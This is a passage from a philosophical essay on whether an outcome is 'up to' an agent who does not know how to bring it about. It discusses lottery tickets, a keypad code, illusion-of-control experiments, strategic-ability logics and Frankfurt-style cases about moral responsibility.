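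"Know" may be too strong a word. Kittle notes that philosophers often call a requirement of this kind epistemic while accepting that it does not demand knowledge. Suppose a clerk who is right nine times in ten whispers "left" to Tom, and this time the clerk is right. Tom does not know for certain that the left ticket wins, but it is plausible that picking the winner is now up to him. It is less plausible if he merely dreamt that the left ticket would win. Even then, he has a true belief he can act on, so he will win if he wants to and lose if he wants to. But his belief is true by luck, and one might think his power to win is also a matter of luck. Winning is up to him in this case if a true belief is enough, but not if the belief must be reliable.

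### What do the descriptions refer to?

Kittle agrees with Shabo that the power behind "up to" has an epistemic component, but objects to inferring from this that the phrase creates an intensional context. That claim assumes that the swapped descriptions refer to the same thing, presumably an action. But if Goldman is right about how to count actions, descriptions such as "taking the coffee" and "escaping blame" never refer to the same action, so there are no suitable descriptions to swap. Kittle avoids this problem by siding with Anscombe and Davidson, who hold that one action can have several descriptions.

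This objection applies less to the ticket argument than to arguments about what someone does. The swapped terms, "the left ticket" and "the winning ticket", refer to the same piece of paper on any theory of action, so a follower of Goldman can accept that the swap fails. She and a follower of Anscombe would count Tom's actions differently, but they agree about what he can and can't settle.

### An intensional context without a knowledge requirement

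Shepherd accepts Shabo's claim that "up to" creates an intensional context, but not his epistemic requirement. He can consistently do both because his measure of control gives another reason for the swap to fail. Control is always relative to a plan, and taking the left ticket is a different goal from picking the winner. Across many two-ticket lotteries, Tom would take the left ticket practically every time he tried to, but would pick the winner about half the time. With a hundred tickets, he would pick the winner about once in a hundred tries.

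These figures depend on letting the draw vary from one lottery to the next. Suppose we hold the draw fixed instead, like the power supply during the householder's power cut. Tom then succeeds every time if he plans to win by taking the left ticket, or to lose by taking the right one. Picking the winner would then be up to him even on Shepherd's robust reading.

One could avoid this conclusion by fixing only Tom's goal and letting him choose his means each time. He has no reason to prefer either side, so in trying to win he would pick the left ticket only about half the time. If he had read the result, he would pick it every time. His knowledge therefore affects how much control he has, although it isn't listed among the conditions for control. The account gives the right answer about Tom only if we choose the circumstances and the plan with his ignorance in mind.

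The two positions differ most clearly over someone who succeeds without knowing that he can. Imagine that winning tickets have a faint smell of ink that guides Tom's hand without his noticing. He gets the winner 98 times in 100 when he wants it, and the loser just as often when he wants that, but he thinks he is guessing. Picking the winner is up to him if control is a matter of success rates, but not if he must also be aware that taking a certain ticket would be, or would probably be, taking the winner. If he looked over his record, he would discover that he can win by following his hunches. He would then meet the epistemic requirement too, even if he never learned about the ink.

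### Do people think that choosing a ticket helps them win?

Psychologists have long suspected that people feel more likely to win because they chose the ticket themselves, a mistake close to the one in the ticket argument. The best-known evidence is an experiment Ellen Langer published in 1975, in which she sold $1 lottery tickets to 53 office workers. According to Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, the tickets were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own card, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a card matched to one a chooser had taken.

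*Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?* (Bar-Hillel and Neter, 1996) describes the rest of the design. Each buyer kept one half of a matched pair, and the other half went into a box for the draw. The prize was the $53 the buyers had paid. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter found a pretext to ask how much they would want for their tickets. Buyers who had chosen their tickets asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. Ten of the choosers and five of the others at first refused to sell.

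Each ticket had one chance in 53 of winning $53, so on average it was worth $1. Someone who cared only about the expected winnings would have to think her chance of winning was about 16 percent to ask for $8.67, when it was just under 2 percent. Langer concluded that choosing a ticket had given people an inflated sense of their chances, which she called an illusion of control.

But people may have other reasons to hold on to a ticket. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave numbered tickets to 61 engineering students and offered each a chocolate truffle for swapping tickets with someone else. Thirty-six refused, but only five of them thought their own ticket was more likely to win. Over 90 percent of students agreed to a similar exchange of pens. Bar-Hillel and Neter attribute the difference to possible regret, since someone who swaps tickets and then loses may wish she hadn't. Their evidence is mixed,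 because students were no more willing to swap when they could never find out whether their old ticket had won. The experiment shows that reluctance to part with a ticket is poor evidence that someone overestimates its odds of winning. But it doesn't directly explain why Langer's choosers asked for more, because these students hadn't chosen their tickets.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) suggests two explanations for that. The choosers may have picked a football player they liked, and they may have expected to feel worse about giving up a winning ticket they had chosen themselves.

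Researchers had already had difficulty replicating Langer's finding. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article by Anton Kühberger and colleagues, who failed to replicate her effect and a related one in four experiments. Clark and Wohl report that Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec also struggled to reproduce Langer's effects with coin tosses and dice.

Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, participants either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and they won 20 cents if the winning number was among them. Some were in Tom's position, as the computer had already picked the winning number but not yet revealed it. On a nine-point scale of how likely they felt they were to win, the choosers in this group averaged 5.38 and those given random numbers averaged 5.39. Choosing also made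 no significant difference when the computer picked the number afterwards.

The researchers also checked that their methods could detect an effect. When some numbers were more likely to win than others, and participants knew this, choosers bet 25 cents on average and non-choosers bet 20. When all the numbers had the same chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

People who chose did give themselves better odds in some later experiments, in which the computer hid a dollar in one of several identical boxes. With three boxes, choosers put their chance of having the right one at 35.6 percent on average, compared with 32.1 percent for people given a box at random. But most participants gave exactly the odds chance would predict. The difference came from a minority who thought some boxes were likelier than others. Someone who already believes the middle box is lucky will choose it if she can, and then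 rate her box highly. Klusowski and colleagues conclude that such choices reflect an existing belief and do not create an illusion.

Clark and Wohl find this argument convincing about the bare act of choosing, but they suspect it addresses a simplified version of Langer's view. People who choose lottery numbers often pick family birthdays, or avoid runs such as 1-2-3-4-5-6, because they already think some numbers are better than others. Illusions of control are also more common among people with gambling problems. But a gambler who trusts a lucky number need not be making the mistake in the ticket argument, because he thinks he knows which ticket will win. If he did know, it would be up to him whether he picked the winner.

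## The locked door with an unknown code

The man at the lottery table had an even chance of winning by guesswork. Kittle describes another Tom, who has almost no chance of guessing correctly. He is trapped in a burning building, and the only route not blocked by flames has a locked door with an electronic keypad. The code is 453322, but Tom doesn't know it. His brother Tim is trapped in a different corridor, behind a door with its own keypad, and Tim knows the code. Kittle thinks it is up to Tim whether he escapes, but not up to Tom.

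Tom's fingers work as well as Tim's, and if he typed 453322, his door would open just as reliably. Whether Tom can escape therefore depends on what ability requires, and the main analyses of ability imply different answers.

### What would happen if Tom tried

On the conditional analysis, which philosophers often trace to David Hume, someone can do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. If Tom tried to type 453322, he would type it, so he can. If he tried to escape, he would have to guess the code, and he would almost certainly guess wrong, so he can't. Yet 453322 is the code, so typing it would be escaping. The analysis gives different answers for the same act under different descriptions because "tries to", like "believes", creates an intensional context, so Tom can try to type 453322 without trying to open the door.

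There are a million six-digit codes, from 000000 to 999999, so a single guess has one chance in a million of being right. Each wrong guess also rules out a code. If Tom never repeats himself, the chance that his first *k* guesses all fail is

999,999/1,000,000 × 999,998/999,999 × ... × (1,000,000 − *k*)/(1,000,001 − *k*).

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves (1,000,000 − *k*)/1,000,000, so the chance that one of the guesses works is *k* in a million. A thousand different guesses give him only a one in a thousand chance. At five seconds a guess, they would take him 83 minutes, and trying every code would take 58 days.

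The verdict would change if the code had only three digits. There would be a thousand possible codes, and Tom could try them all in the same 83 minutes. If the fire left him that much time, he would escape if he tried, so on the conditional analysis he could escape. That seems right because, although he wouldn't know the code at the start, he would know a procedure that works for any code.

Partial knowledge helps too. Suppose Tom notices that the 2, 3, 4 and 5 keys are worn and the others look new. If the code uses all four of those digits and no others, only 1,560 codes are left, and a thousand guesses give him a 64 percent chance of opening the door.

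The conditional analysis has well-known problems unrelated to knowledge. Tim might be too frightened to try, like the man with a phobia of switches. It would then be odd to say that he can escape, even though he would if he tried. Or he might mistype the code, as a good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt. He could fail this way and still be able to open the door. Defenders can reply to the second objection that Tim had the general ability to open the door and lacked only the specific ability on that occasion.

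### What is possible for Tom

On the modal analysis, someone can do a thing if they do it in at least one relevant possible situation. Whether they can do it therefore depends on which situations are relevant. In *How (Not) To Think About the Sense of 'Able' Relevant to Free Will*, Kittle (2021) explains a widely held account by the linguist Angelika Kratzer, on which "can" is always relative to some set of facts. "Tom can open the door" is short for something like "in view of his working fingers and the working keypad, Tom can open the door". The speaker's intentions and the setting determine which facts the sentence leaves unstated.

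Adding Tom's ignorance to those facts does not give the right answer about him, because he could guess the code while knowing nothing about it. On the simplest form of the modal analysis, one possible situation in which he guesses correctly is enough to make it true that he can escape.

Anthony Kenny raised a more general objection in the 1970s. Anyone can draw a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but it doesn't follow that they can draw a red one on request or that they can draw a black one on request. Yet if it is possible that a card is red or black, then it is possible that it is red or possible that it is black. So ability doesn't follow the same logic as possibility. As Kittle points out, this defeats only definitions of "can" that use a single possibility operator, and several philosophers have answered Kenny by using more than one.

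Mark Brown's account is of this kind. It requires that some act open to the agent succeed in every relevant situation in which she performs it. Typing 453322 is such an act for Tom if the code is 453322 in all the relevant situations. If we also include situations with different codes, because for all Tom knows he is in one of them, then no string of digits works in all of them and he can't escape. So on Brown's account, Tom's ignorance matters only if we let it determine which situations are relevant.

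Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, distinguishes what is accessible to an agent from what is under her local control. If someone rolls a six with a fair die, that was accessible to her because she did it, but it was not under her local control, which requires success in all the situations most like the actual one. Similarly, if Tom happened to type 453322 as his first guess, his escape would be accessible to him but not under his local control, since he could easily have typed something else.

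Good odds are not enough for Kikkert either. A person who rolls the die hoping for a number below six will usually get one, but not by exercising an ability. One reason good odds are not enough is that small risks add up. A translator with a small chance of error in each sentence has a large chance of error somewhere in a long text. If good odds were enough, she could exercise an ability in translating each sentence and still need luck to get the whole text right. Requiring success in all the nearest situations avoids this problem, but it makes control harder to have than on Shepherd's account, which measures control by a success rate.

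### Kittle's four kinds of ability

Kittle builds awareness into the definition of ability itself. He begins with a kind that leaves it out. An agent S is non-intentionally able to do A in circumstances X if and only if:

1. S is able to do B intentionally in X, and
2. S's doing B intentionally in X would be his doing A.

In Tom's case, B is typing 453322 and A is escaping. He can type those digits intentionally, as he can any others, and typing them would be escaping, so he has the non-intentional ability to escape. Clause 1 of Kittle's definition already mentions what S is able to do intentionally, so the definition doesn't explain ability from scratch.

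Non-intentional abilities are very easy to have. In Kittle's example, Phillip turns on a lamp, which heats its tungsten filament to about 2,500 degrees Celsius. Phillip doesn't know what the filament is made of, but he had the non-intentional ability to heat it to that temperature. He also has the non-intentional ability to bring about anything else that would reliably follow from something he can do on purpose. Kittle concludes that such abilities give an agent little control, if any.

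A doxastic ability (from the Greek for "belief") needs a third clause:

3. S is "cognitively sensitive" to the fact that by doing B he would be doing A.

Tim satisfies this clause and Tom doesn't. Kittle borrows the phrase from the philosopher Derk Pereboom and leaves its exact meaning open. Pereboom uses it to mean that the agent must believe to some significant degree that acting in a certain way would, or probably would, have a certain result. Tom still doesn't meet that standard after he notices the worn keys. He has good reason to believe that one of 1,560 codes will work, but he doesn't believe to any significant degree that any particular code will.

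Both definitions use "would", which makes the abilities reliable. Replacing "would" with "might" defines a weak version of each ability, although Kittle adds that reliability is a spectrum. Tom arguably has the weak doxastic ability to escape. He can type 453322, doing so might open the door (in fact it would), and he is aware that it might, because he is aware that any code might.

On the analysis Kittle thinks is roughly right, it is up to an agent whether she does something if and only if she has both a reliable doxastic ability to do it and a reliable doxastic ability to refrain. Tom has a reliable doxastic ability to refrain from opening the door, because he can keep his hands off the keypad, but he lacks a reliable doxastic ability to open it. Tim has both. Kittle's definitions therefore match the intuition he started from. He requires less for acting freely, where one of the two abilities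 can be weak.

### Did Simon control the fire alarm?

Kittle offers the brothers as evidence in a wider dispute about how knowledge bears on moral responsibility. On the divided view, Ginet's hotel guest Simon controlled the fire alarm he set off by mistake, and his ignorance excuses him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, the divided view is orthodox, and John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza are among its best-known defenders. Other philosophers, including Neil Levy, make the epistemic condition part of the control condition. A third group denies that responsibility has a distinctive epistemic condition.

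Ginet's conditions for blame show how the divided view works. Simkulet (2015) quotes them in full in *On Derivative Moral Responsibility and the Epistemic Connection Required for Moral Responsibility*. The control part requires, roughly, that at some point the agent could have acted differently, and that she could then have avoided the movement that did the harm. It doesn't mention her beliefs. The epistemic part requires that she actively and correctly believed that what she was doing would or might lead to such a harm, or that she was ignorant through some earlier fault. Simon meets the control requirement but not the epistemic one.

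Ginet's conditions also cover harms that someone fails to prevent, so we can apply them to the burning building. Suppose another person dies because Tom's door stays shut. Tom could have made six finger movements that would have saved her. On the divided view, he had the control needed for blame, and only his ignorance of the code excuses him.

Kittle finds it implausible that Tom controls whether he escapes, and many people will agree. Mele made a similar argument about an example from Fischer and Ravizza, which Montminy retells in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (2021). Kit carefully backs his car out of the garage and kills a kitten that he had no way of knowing was there. Fischer and Ravizza say that Kit acted freely and that his ignorance excuses him. Mele replied that Kit freely moved the car but did not freely run over the kitten. If people act freely only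 when they know what they are doing, Kit's lack of freedom already excuses him, and moral responsibility does not need a separate condition on knowledge.

Mele's official conclusion, in *Moral responsibility for actions* (2010), is more cautious. He argues that Fischer and Ravizza have not shown that responsibility has epistemic requirements beyond those for acting freely, and concludes that the relation between the two sets of requirements is still an open question. Shabo goes further and holds that awareness is implicit in the claim that something is up to someone.

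Montminy answers with an example of Levy's. A grandfather who hadn't been told about Betty's allergy gives her peanut butter, and she has a severe allergic reaction. Levy says that the grandfather's lack of control over the reaction is enough to excuse him. But Montminy asks about the act of giving her the peanut butter. The grandfather did that freely and intentionally, and he knew he was doing it. It was also wrong, given her allergy. Since he acted freely, he must be excused for some other reason, which is that he didn't know the act was wrong, or perhaps that he didn't know it would harm her. So a person can act freely without having the knowledge that blame requires.

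This seems to me right about blame, but it doesn't put Tom in control of his escape.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists four things an agent may need to be aware of: her action, its moral significance, its consequences and her alternatives. On Montminy's argument, control doesn't require awareness of moral significance, since Tim can leave or stay as he likes even if he has no idea which he ought to do. Tom's ignorance is different, because he doesn't know what typing a given code would do. Montminy accepts that people do something freely only if they know they are doing it, which implies that Simon didn't freely set off the alarm. Kittle expects control to require the same awareness that moral responsibility requires, but the peanut butter example suggests that this is too much.

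Careless ignorance is a harder case for those who make awareness part of control. In Ginet's second version of the story, the switch is red, oversized and high on the wall, with "FIRE ALARM" in large white letters below it. Simon is so intent on finding a light that he doesn't take this in. Ginet thinks Simon deserves some indignation, though less than if he had meant to set off the alarm. But Simon is as unaware of what he is doing as he was in the first version, so if awareness is part of control, he has no more control over the alarm than he had then.

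One reply is that Simon's responsibility is derivative, like the drunk driver's, and goes back to an earlier failure to pay attention. Simkulet gives this reply but doubts that Ginet has described such a failure, since the room may have been dark or Simon may have just stubbed his toe. Sometimes there is no earlier fault. Montminy discusses George Sher's example of Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets talking to other parents and forgets the dog. If she is to blame, it is probably because she should have remembered, given her evidence and her normal memory.

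Another reply is to loosen the awareness requirement to include what an agent is in a position to notice. Simon then controlled the alarm in the second version but not in the first, because the second had a label he could have read, though he never did. This is less strange than it sounds, since the label makes the result easier to bring about for anyone who looks.

A further difficulty arises if Simon hates the hotel and would have flipped the switch even more eagerly had he known what it did. Philosophers usually assume that ignorance excuses people only if they acted because of it, and Simon didn't. On the divided view, he controlled the alarm and has no excuse. But if ignorance removes control, he lacked control however spiteful he was. Someone who holds this second view can still blame him for his spite, but less easily for the alarm.

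Both sides excuse the original Simon, so in most cases they will blame the same people. They differ over what counts as putting someone in control. For example, a rule might require that a night guard have control of a building's fire doors, and the owner might install an unlabelled button that opens them all without telling the guard what it does. On the divided view, the owner has followed the rule but kept the guard ill-informed. If awareness is part of control, the owner has broken the rule. The second answer fits the rule's purpose better, because the button is no help in a fire if the guard doesn't know what it does.

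### Strategies an agent knows will work

Tom's problem also arises when computer scientists design teams of robots or software agents. They describe what each agent can do and observe, then use logics of strategic ability to work out what the agents can bring about, alone or together. A strategy specifies what an agent does in each situation. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) notes that when agents have imperfect information, their strategies have to be compatible with what they can observe. Tom can't follow the strategy "type whatever the code is" because he doesn't know the code.

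The logic ATEL adds knowledge to ATL, an older logic of strategies. According to *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026), the original version of ATEL defined strategies without considering whether agents knew enough to carry them out.

Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, illustrate the problem with a traveller at a fork in the road. She knows from a sign that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. She knows that she has a strategy for reaching prosperity, but she doesn't know what it is. In their notation, S<sub>a</sub>*p* ("agent *a* has a strategy to achieve *p*") is true of the traveller, but H<sub>a</sub>*p* ("*a* knows how to achieve *p*") is false.

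The difference is the order of two quantifiers. Let *w* range over the situations Tom can't tell apart, one for each possible code, and let *s* range over the six-digit strings he could type. ∀*w* means "for every situation *w*", and ∃*s* means "there is a string *s* such that".

- **Tom knows that some strategy works:** ∀*w* ∃*s* (typing *s* opens the door in *w*)
- **There is a strategy that Tom knows to work:** ∃*s* ∀*w* (typing *s* opens the door in *w*)

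The first formula is true of Tom, because whatever the code is, some string matches it. The second is false of him, because no single string opens the door in all million situations. Both are true of Tim, who has ruled out every situation but one. Logicians call a strategy uniform if it prescribes the same action in situations the agent can't tell apart. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) explains that several logics define know-how as having a uniform strategy that succeeds in all those situations.

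If Tom has time for many guesses, we can let *s* range over sequences of strings. A sequence of a thousand different codes opens the door in a thousand of the situations and fails in the other 999,000. A sequence of all million codes opens it in every situation, so if Tom had 58 days, the second formula would be true of him too.

Kittle's abilities correspond fairly well to these formulas. Tom's non-intentional ability to escape requires only a string that opens the door in the actual situation, whatever he knows. The second formula is close to a doxastic ability, but stricter. Suppose Tim can't quite rule out that someone changed his code this morning. Then his string fails in a situation he can't distinguish from the real one, so the second formula is false. Yet if the old code still works and he is 99 percent sure that it does, escaping seems to be up to him. The formulas don't weight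 the situations an agent can't rule out by how likely they are.

Tim may know the code now but forget it on the way to the door. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) says that defining what it means to know a strategy is non-trivial when a process has several stages, and discusses a definition that seems to work for agents who never forget what they knew.

A designer can also change what agents can do. *I Would If I Could* (2026) presents a logic for giving actions to agents and taking actions away. In this logic, an agent can learn something from whether a conditional action is available. If Tom had a lever that he could pull only when the code began with 4, and he found that he could pull it, he would know the first digit and have 100,000 codes left to try.

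### From know-how to blame

Naumov and Tao have used such logics to define when an agent is blamable for an outcome. Their 2018 paper, *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, starts with a definition that ignores knowledge. An agent is blamable for an outcome if it happened and she had a strategy that would have prevented it. Their example is a man whose two-year-old granddaughter died after another child shot her with his gun. He did nothing that guaranteed her death, but he could have prevented it by keeping the gun somewhere safe.

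By this definition, Tom is blamable for staying trapped, because typing 453322 would have got him out. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, correct the definition with a traffic example. A self-driving truck approaches an intersection where it should give way to a car, but its brakes have failed. The driver of the car can see that the truck isn't slowing down, but not how fast it is going. What happens depends on both vehicles:

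| | Car slows down | Car speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **Truck is fast** | No collision | Collision |
| **Truck is slow** | Collision | No collision |

The truck is in fact slow, the driver brakes, and they collide. Speeding up would have prevented the collision, but she couldn't tell which row applied, and neither action is safe in both. Naumov and Tao doubt that a court would hold her responsible, so they count an agent as blamable only if it had a strategy that would prevent the outcome in every initial situation it can't distinguish from the real one. The driver had no such strategy, so she isn't blamable. A self-driving car that has received the truck's exact speed by radio can tell which row applies, so it is blamable for the collision if it slows down anyway.

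In symbols, an agent is blamable for φ if φ is true and

∃*s* ∀*w* (if the agent does *s* in *w*, then φ is false).

This is the second formula for the door, with "φ is false" in place of "the door opens". So Tom is not blamable for staying trapped, but Tim would be if he didn't bother to type his code. "Blamable" here applies to any outcome, good or bad, so it is closer to the power to prevent something than to moral responsibility.

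The definition also covers groups, and it combines what their members know. Suppose Tom and a colleague are at the door together, and each knows a different three of the six digits and their places, so their combined knowledge rules out every code but 453322. If the door stays shut, the pair is blamable, even if neither has told the other anything. That seems fair if they could have talked, but harsh if the smoke alarm was too loud for them to hear each other.

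Simon's case is a more serious problem for the definition. He can't tell whether he is looking at a light switch or an alarm switch, but the alarm stays silent either way if he leaves it alone. He therefore has a strategy that prevents the alarm in every situation he can't distinguish from the real one, so under the definition he is blamable for setting it off. Kit is blamable for the kitten's death for the same reason, because he could have left the car in the garage. The definition excuses people who don't know how to prevent a harm, but not people who don't know that they are about to cause one. To excuse Simon, it would also have to depend on whether he had any reason to expect an alarm. Naumov and Tao's games can't represent that, because they specify which situations an agent can't rule out, but not how likely the agent thinks each one is.

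## Preventing an explosion without knowing it

Simon unknowingly set off an alarm. Shabo describes a man, Jones, who could have prevented an explosion but didn't know it. Jones deliberately sets off a bomb by keying a code into his phone. He is saving the cup of coffee beside him until he has finished, but one sip would have paralysed him before he completed the code.

The example belongs to a long debate about the principle of alternative possibilities, which states that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently. The principle would explain why nobody blames a man for breaking a window when the wind throws him against it. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a kind of case meant to refute the principle, and Shabo's bomber is a variation on Frankfurt's case.

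### Frankfurt's strategy

*Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing* (Hunt and Shabo, 2013) describes a case in which a man called Black wants Jones to kill Smith. Black would rather not interfere, but he has a device that can control what Jones decides. If Jones is going to decide to kill Smith anyway, the device leaves him alone. Otherwise it makes him decide to. Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, so the device does nothing. He could not have decided otherwise, yet he seems just as blameworthy as he would have been without Black. If he is, the principle is false.

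Usually, whatever makes an act unavoidable also causes it, as the wind does. Frankfurt's strategy separates the two, since Black makes the killing unavoidable but plays no part in causing it.

Defenders of the principle often reply that Jones still has some alternative. But some alternatives are clearly irrelevant to responsibility, and the three versions of Shabo's bomber help show which ones matter.

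### A roof and two cups of coffee

In every version, Black wants the bomb to go off and is ready to force Jones to continue. Kittle calls the versions No Cup, Original Cup and Fresh Cup.

In No Cup, Jones would twitch if he were about to change his mind, and Black would see the twitch and step in. There is also a 1 percent chance that the rumble of a passing plane will bring down the roof of Jones's office, in which case he would run away without deciding anything about the bomb. The roof holds. Things could have gone differently, but whether the roof fell obviously has nothing to do with whether Jones is to blame.

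In Original Cup, Jones is resisting an urge to drink his coffee. Black has worked out that a sip would reveal nothing about Jones's intentions, so Black would not step in if Jones took one. Neither man knows that the coffee contains a fast-acting poison. If Jones had taken a sip, the bomb would not have gone off, and he would have escaped blame for setting it off, though perhaps not for trying.

In Fresh Cup the coffee is harmless, but Black knows that Jones would decide to take a sip only if he were having second thoughts. If Jones took a sip, Black would force him to finish the code on time. The bomb would go off either way, but Jones would not be to blame for it.

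Taking a sip is up to Jones in both coffee cases, since the cup is in front of him and nothing stops him from drinking. If an outcome were up to someone whenever they controlled something that would settle it, then escaping blame would be up to Jones too. Shabo denies that it is. He distinguishes these kinds of alternative:

- A **mere alternative** is possible given the past and the laws of nature, but the agent lacks the ability to bring it about. The falling roof is one.
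- An **enabling alternative** is one that the agent has the ability to bring about. Jones's sip is one in both coffee cases.
- A **robust alternative** is an enabling alternative that it is up to the agent whether to bring about. Only an alternative of this kind could help to explain why someone is responsible. On Shabo's view, Jones has none.

Jones is in some ways worse placed than Tom at the keypad. Tom knows he doesn't have the code he needs, whereas Jones wrongly thinks he can prevent the explosion if he just stops keying. If Jones tried to prevent the explosion in Original Cup, he would fail, because Black would make him carry on keying and he has no reason to try the one thing that would work.

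Someone who separates control from knowledge might reply that Jones had the power to prevent the explosion, so Original Cup does not threaten the principle. But suppose we remove the poison and keep Black in place. Jones then loses his only alternative, and the principle implies that he is no longer responsible for the explosion. Yet he does exactly the same things for the same reasons, so it is hard to believe that his guilt depends on what was in a cup he never touched.

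In 2012 Derk Pereboom proposed a criterion that deals with the poison. For someone who has done something immoral to have had a robust alternative, it requires that:

1. she could instead have voluntarily acted, or refrained from acting, in a way that would have left her blameless; and
2. she was sensitive to this, so that she believed to some significant degree that by doing so she would be, or would probably be, blameless.

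Jones meets the first requirement in both coffee cases but fails the second, which Shabo thinks is already implicit in "up to". In Original Cup, Jones would meet both if the poisoner had left a warning on the cup and Jones had read it.

### Can Black tell what Jones is going to do?

Frankfurt said only that Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide, but Black must still judge by some sign, such as a twitch. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet used this to pose a dilemma. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, something has determined his decision in advance, and people who think determined decisions are never free won't agree that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones may still decide otherwise, so he has an alternative. Kittle thinks all three bomber cases fail to refute the principle for this reason. The cases can still show that a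 falling roof and an unsuspected poison are the wrong kind of alternative.

David Hunt and Pereboom independently devised cases that avoid the dilemma. In these cases, the agent has to take some mental step before she can decide otherwise, and the device responds if she takes it. In Hunt's version, Jones would first have to consider sparing Smith. Considering it would not settle his decision, so Black doesn't need a sign that guarantees what Jones will decide.

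In Pereboom's version, Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction for a registration fee he paid when he bought a house. He knows that the claim is illegal, that he probably won't get caught, and that he could convincingly plead ignorance if he did. He could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only if he first gave those reasons a certain amount of attention. He can give them that attention if he chooses, and he might still cheat afterwards. Without his knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that would detect that attention and make him decide to cheat. Joe never gives the moral reasons that much attention. He decides to cheat, and the device stays idle.

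Christopher Franklin and David Palmer object that Joe could at least have avoided deciding when he did. Suppose he decided at noon. If he had begun to think about morality at noon instead, the device would have needed a moment to work, and the decision would have come later. They hold that Joe is responsible only for deciding at noon, which he could have avoided. Hunt and Shabo reply that people don't ordinarily tie responsibility for a decision to the moment it was made. If Joe is also responsible simply for deciding to cheat, he is responsible for something he could not avoid.

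Widerker defended the principle differently. He argued that Joe is to blame because he didn't do his reasonable best to avoid the decision. Joe ought to have thought about his moral reasons, and if he had, the device would have taken over and the decision would not have been his fault. On this view, Joe's responsibility is derivative, like the drunk driver's. Pereboom answered with a case in which Joe could decide against cheating only after imagining a severe punishment. Nobody has a duty to imagine that, so there is no earlier failure to blame Joe for.

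Kittle agrees that Widerker focused on the wrong moment. By the time Joe sits down to his tax return, it is too late, just as it is for the drunk driver when he gets into his car. Kittle's own reply depends on what Joe knows.

Kittle holds that Joe has a robust alternative if Joe knows that thinking about morality is a way to avoid cheating. Joe could then have avoided the particular decision he made on his own, and he knew how. Kittle distinguishes that decision from the general fact that Joe decides to cheat in one way or another, which was inevitable.

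If Joe doesn't know this, he lacks the doxastic ability to refrain. His decision then follows almost automatically from his character, and he may be responsible for having that character. Kittle imagines that Joe's pious parents warned him against greed, and that he repeatedly and deliberately shut out moral considerations, knowing that this would become a habit. In that case, Joe is responsible for the decision because of those earlier choices. If he did not help form his character in this way, Kittle denies that he is responsible.

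Defending the principle this way has a serious drawback. Many people would blame Joe for cheating without asking how he became selfish, and Kittle's reply makes their judgement depend on a history they don't know. Pereboom also describes Joe's selfish desire as "not always overriding", which doesn't sound like a man acting on autopilot. In Kittle's favour, though, Joe cannot decide against cheating until he has taken a step whose use he doesn't know about.

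### Keeping one's options open

Pereboom later described an agent who does know what the mental step would do. This Jones is a well-paid voter with two minutes in a booth to vote for or against a modest tax cut for people like him. He thinks voting for it is, on balance, barely wrong. Before he could decide to vote against it, he would have to vividly imagine his boss finding out and denying him a promotion. He understands that imagining this would put him in a position to vote against the cut, though he might still vote for it. If he did imagine it, a device in his brain would detect this and make him vote for the cut. He doesn't imagine it and votes for the cut on his own.

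By Pereboom's criterion, Jones has no robust alternative. Even without the device, imagining his boss's reaction would not have made him blameless, because he would still have had to decide how to vote. Kittle (2018) argues in *When is an alternative possibility robust?* that this criterion is too strong, and that Jones needed only a way to keep his options open.

Kittle's main example is Pete, who has to choose his meal in advance for a charity dinner. Pete has heard of only one option, a baked butternut squash. He can order it at once by email, or he can log in to a website and look at the full menu, after which he could still order the squash. He sends the email. Kittle thinks that looking at the menu was a robust alternative, even if a bus would have run Pete over before he chose or an intervener would have made him choose the squash. When Pete sent the email, he knew he could have left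 the question open.

Kittle therefore proposes a new criterion. For someone who has done something immoral to have had a robust alternative:

1. She could have done something else that would not have added to her blame for acts of that kind.
2. She was sensitive to this.
3. She believed that doing it would either free her from blame or keep her options open.
4. She could have done it for one of those purposes.

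The belief that the third condition requires may be false, since an intervener may be waiting to close off the other options, as in the voting booth case. Kittle tentatively adds the fourth condition because of a case in which a person who likes squeaky sounds presses a squeaky button that she knows will destroy a village. She could have left the button alone, but only because she wanted silence, not to spare the village. Kittle doubts that an alternative so remote from the moral reasons can explain why she is to blame.

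Under this criterion, the bomber's motives matter. If Jones could have taken a sip of coffee to give himself a moment to reconsider, the sip was a robust alternative, even though he knew nothing about the poison or about Black. He may well have been able to do this in Fresh Cup, where a sip would be a sign of second thoughts. If he could have sipped only because he was thirsty, the sip was not robust. In either case, it was not up to him whether he escaped blame for the explosion, because he didn't know that a sip would have that effect. At most, it was up to him whether he committed himself at that moment.

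Hunt and Shabo had proposed a test that counts against this view. In it, the device is removed, and the voter pauses to imagine his boss's reaction but votes for the tax cut anyway. The pause doesn't make him any less to blame, so it is unclear how an unused chance to pause could explain why he is to blame when the device is there. Kittle replies that even a decision to vote against the cut would fail this test, because someone who decides to do the right thing and then changes his mind is usually no less to blame. Yet deciding not to do wrong is a robust alternative to deciding to do it, if anything is. The reply defeats the test as a general requirement, but the positive case for Kittle's criterion still rests mostly on examples like Pete.

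### Must an action be avoidable?

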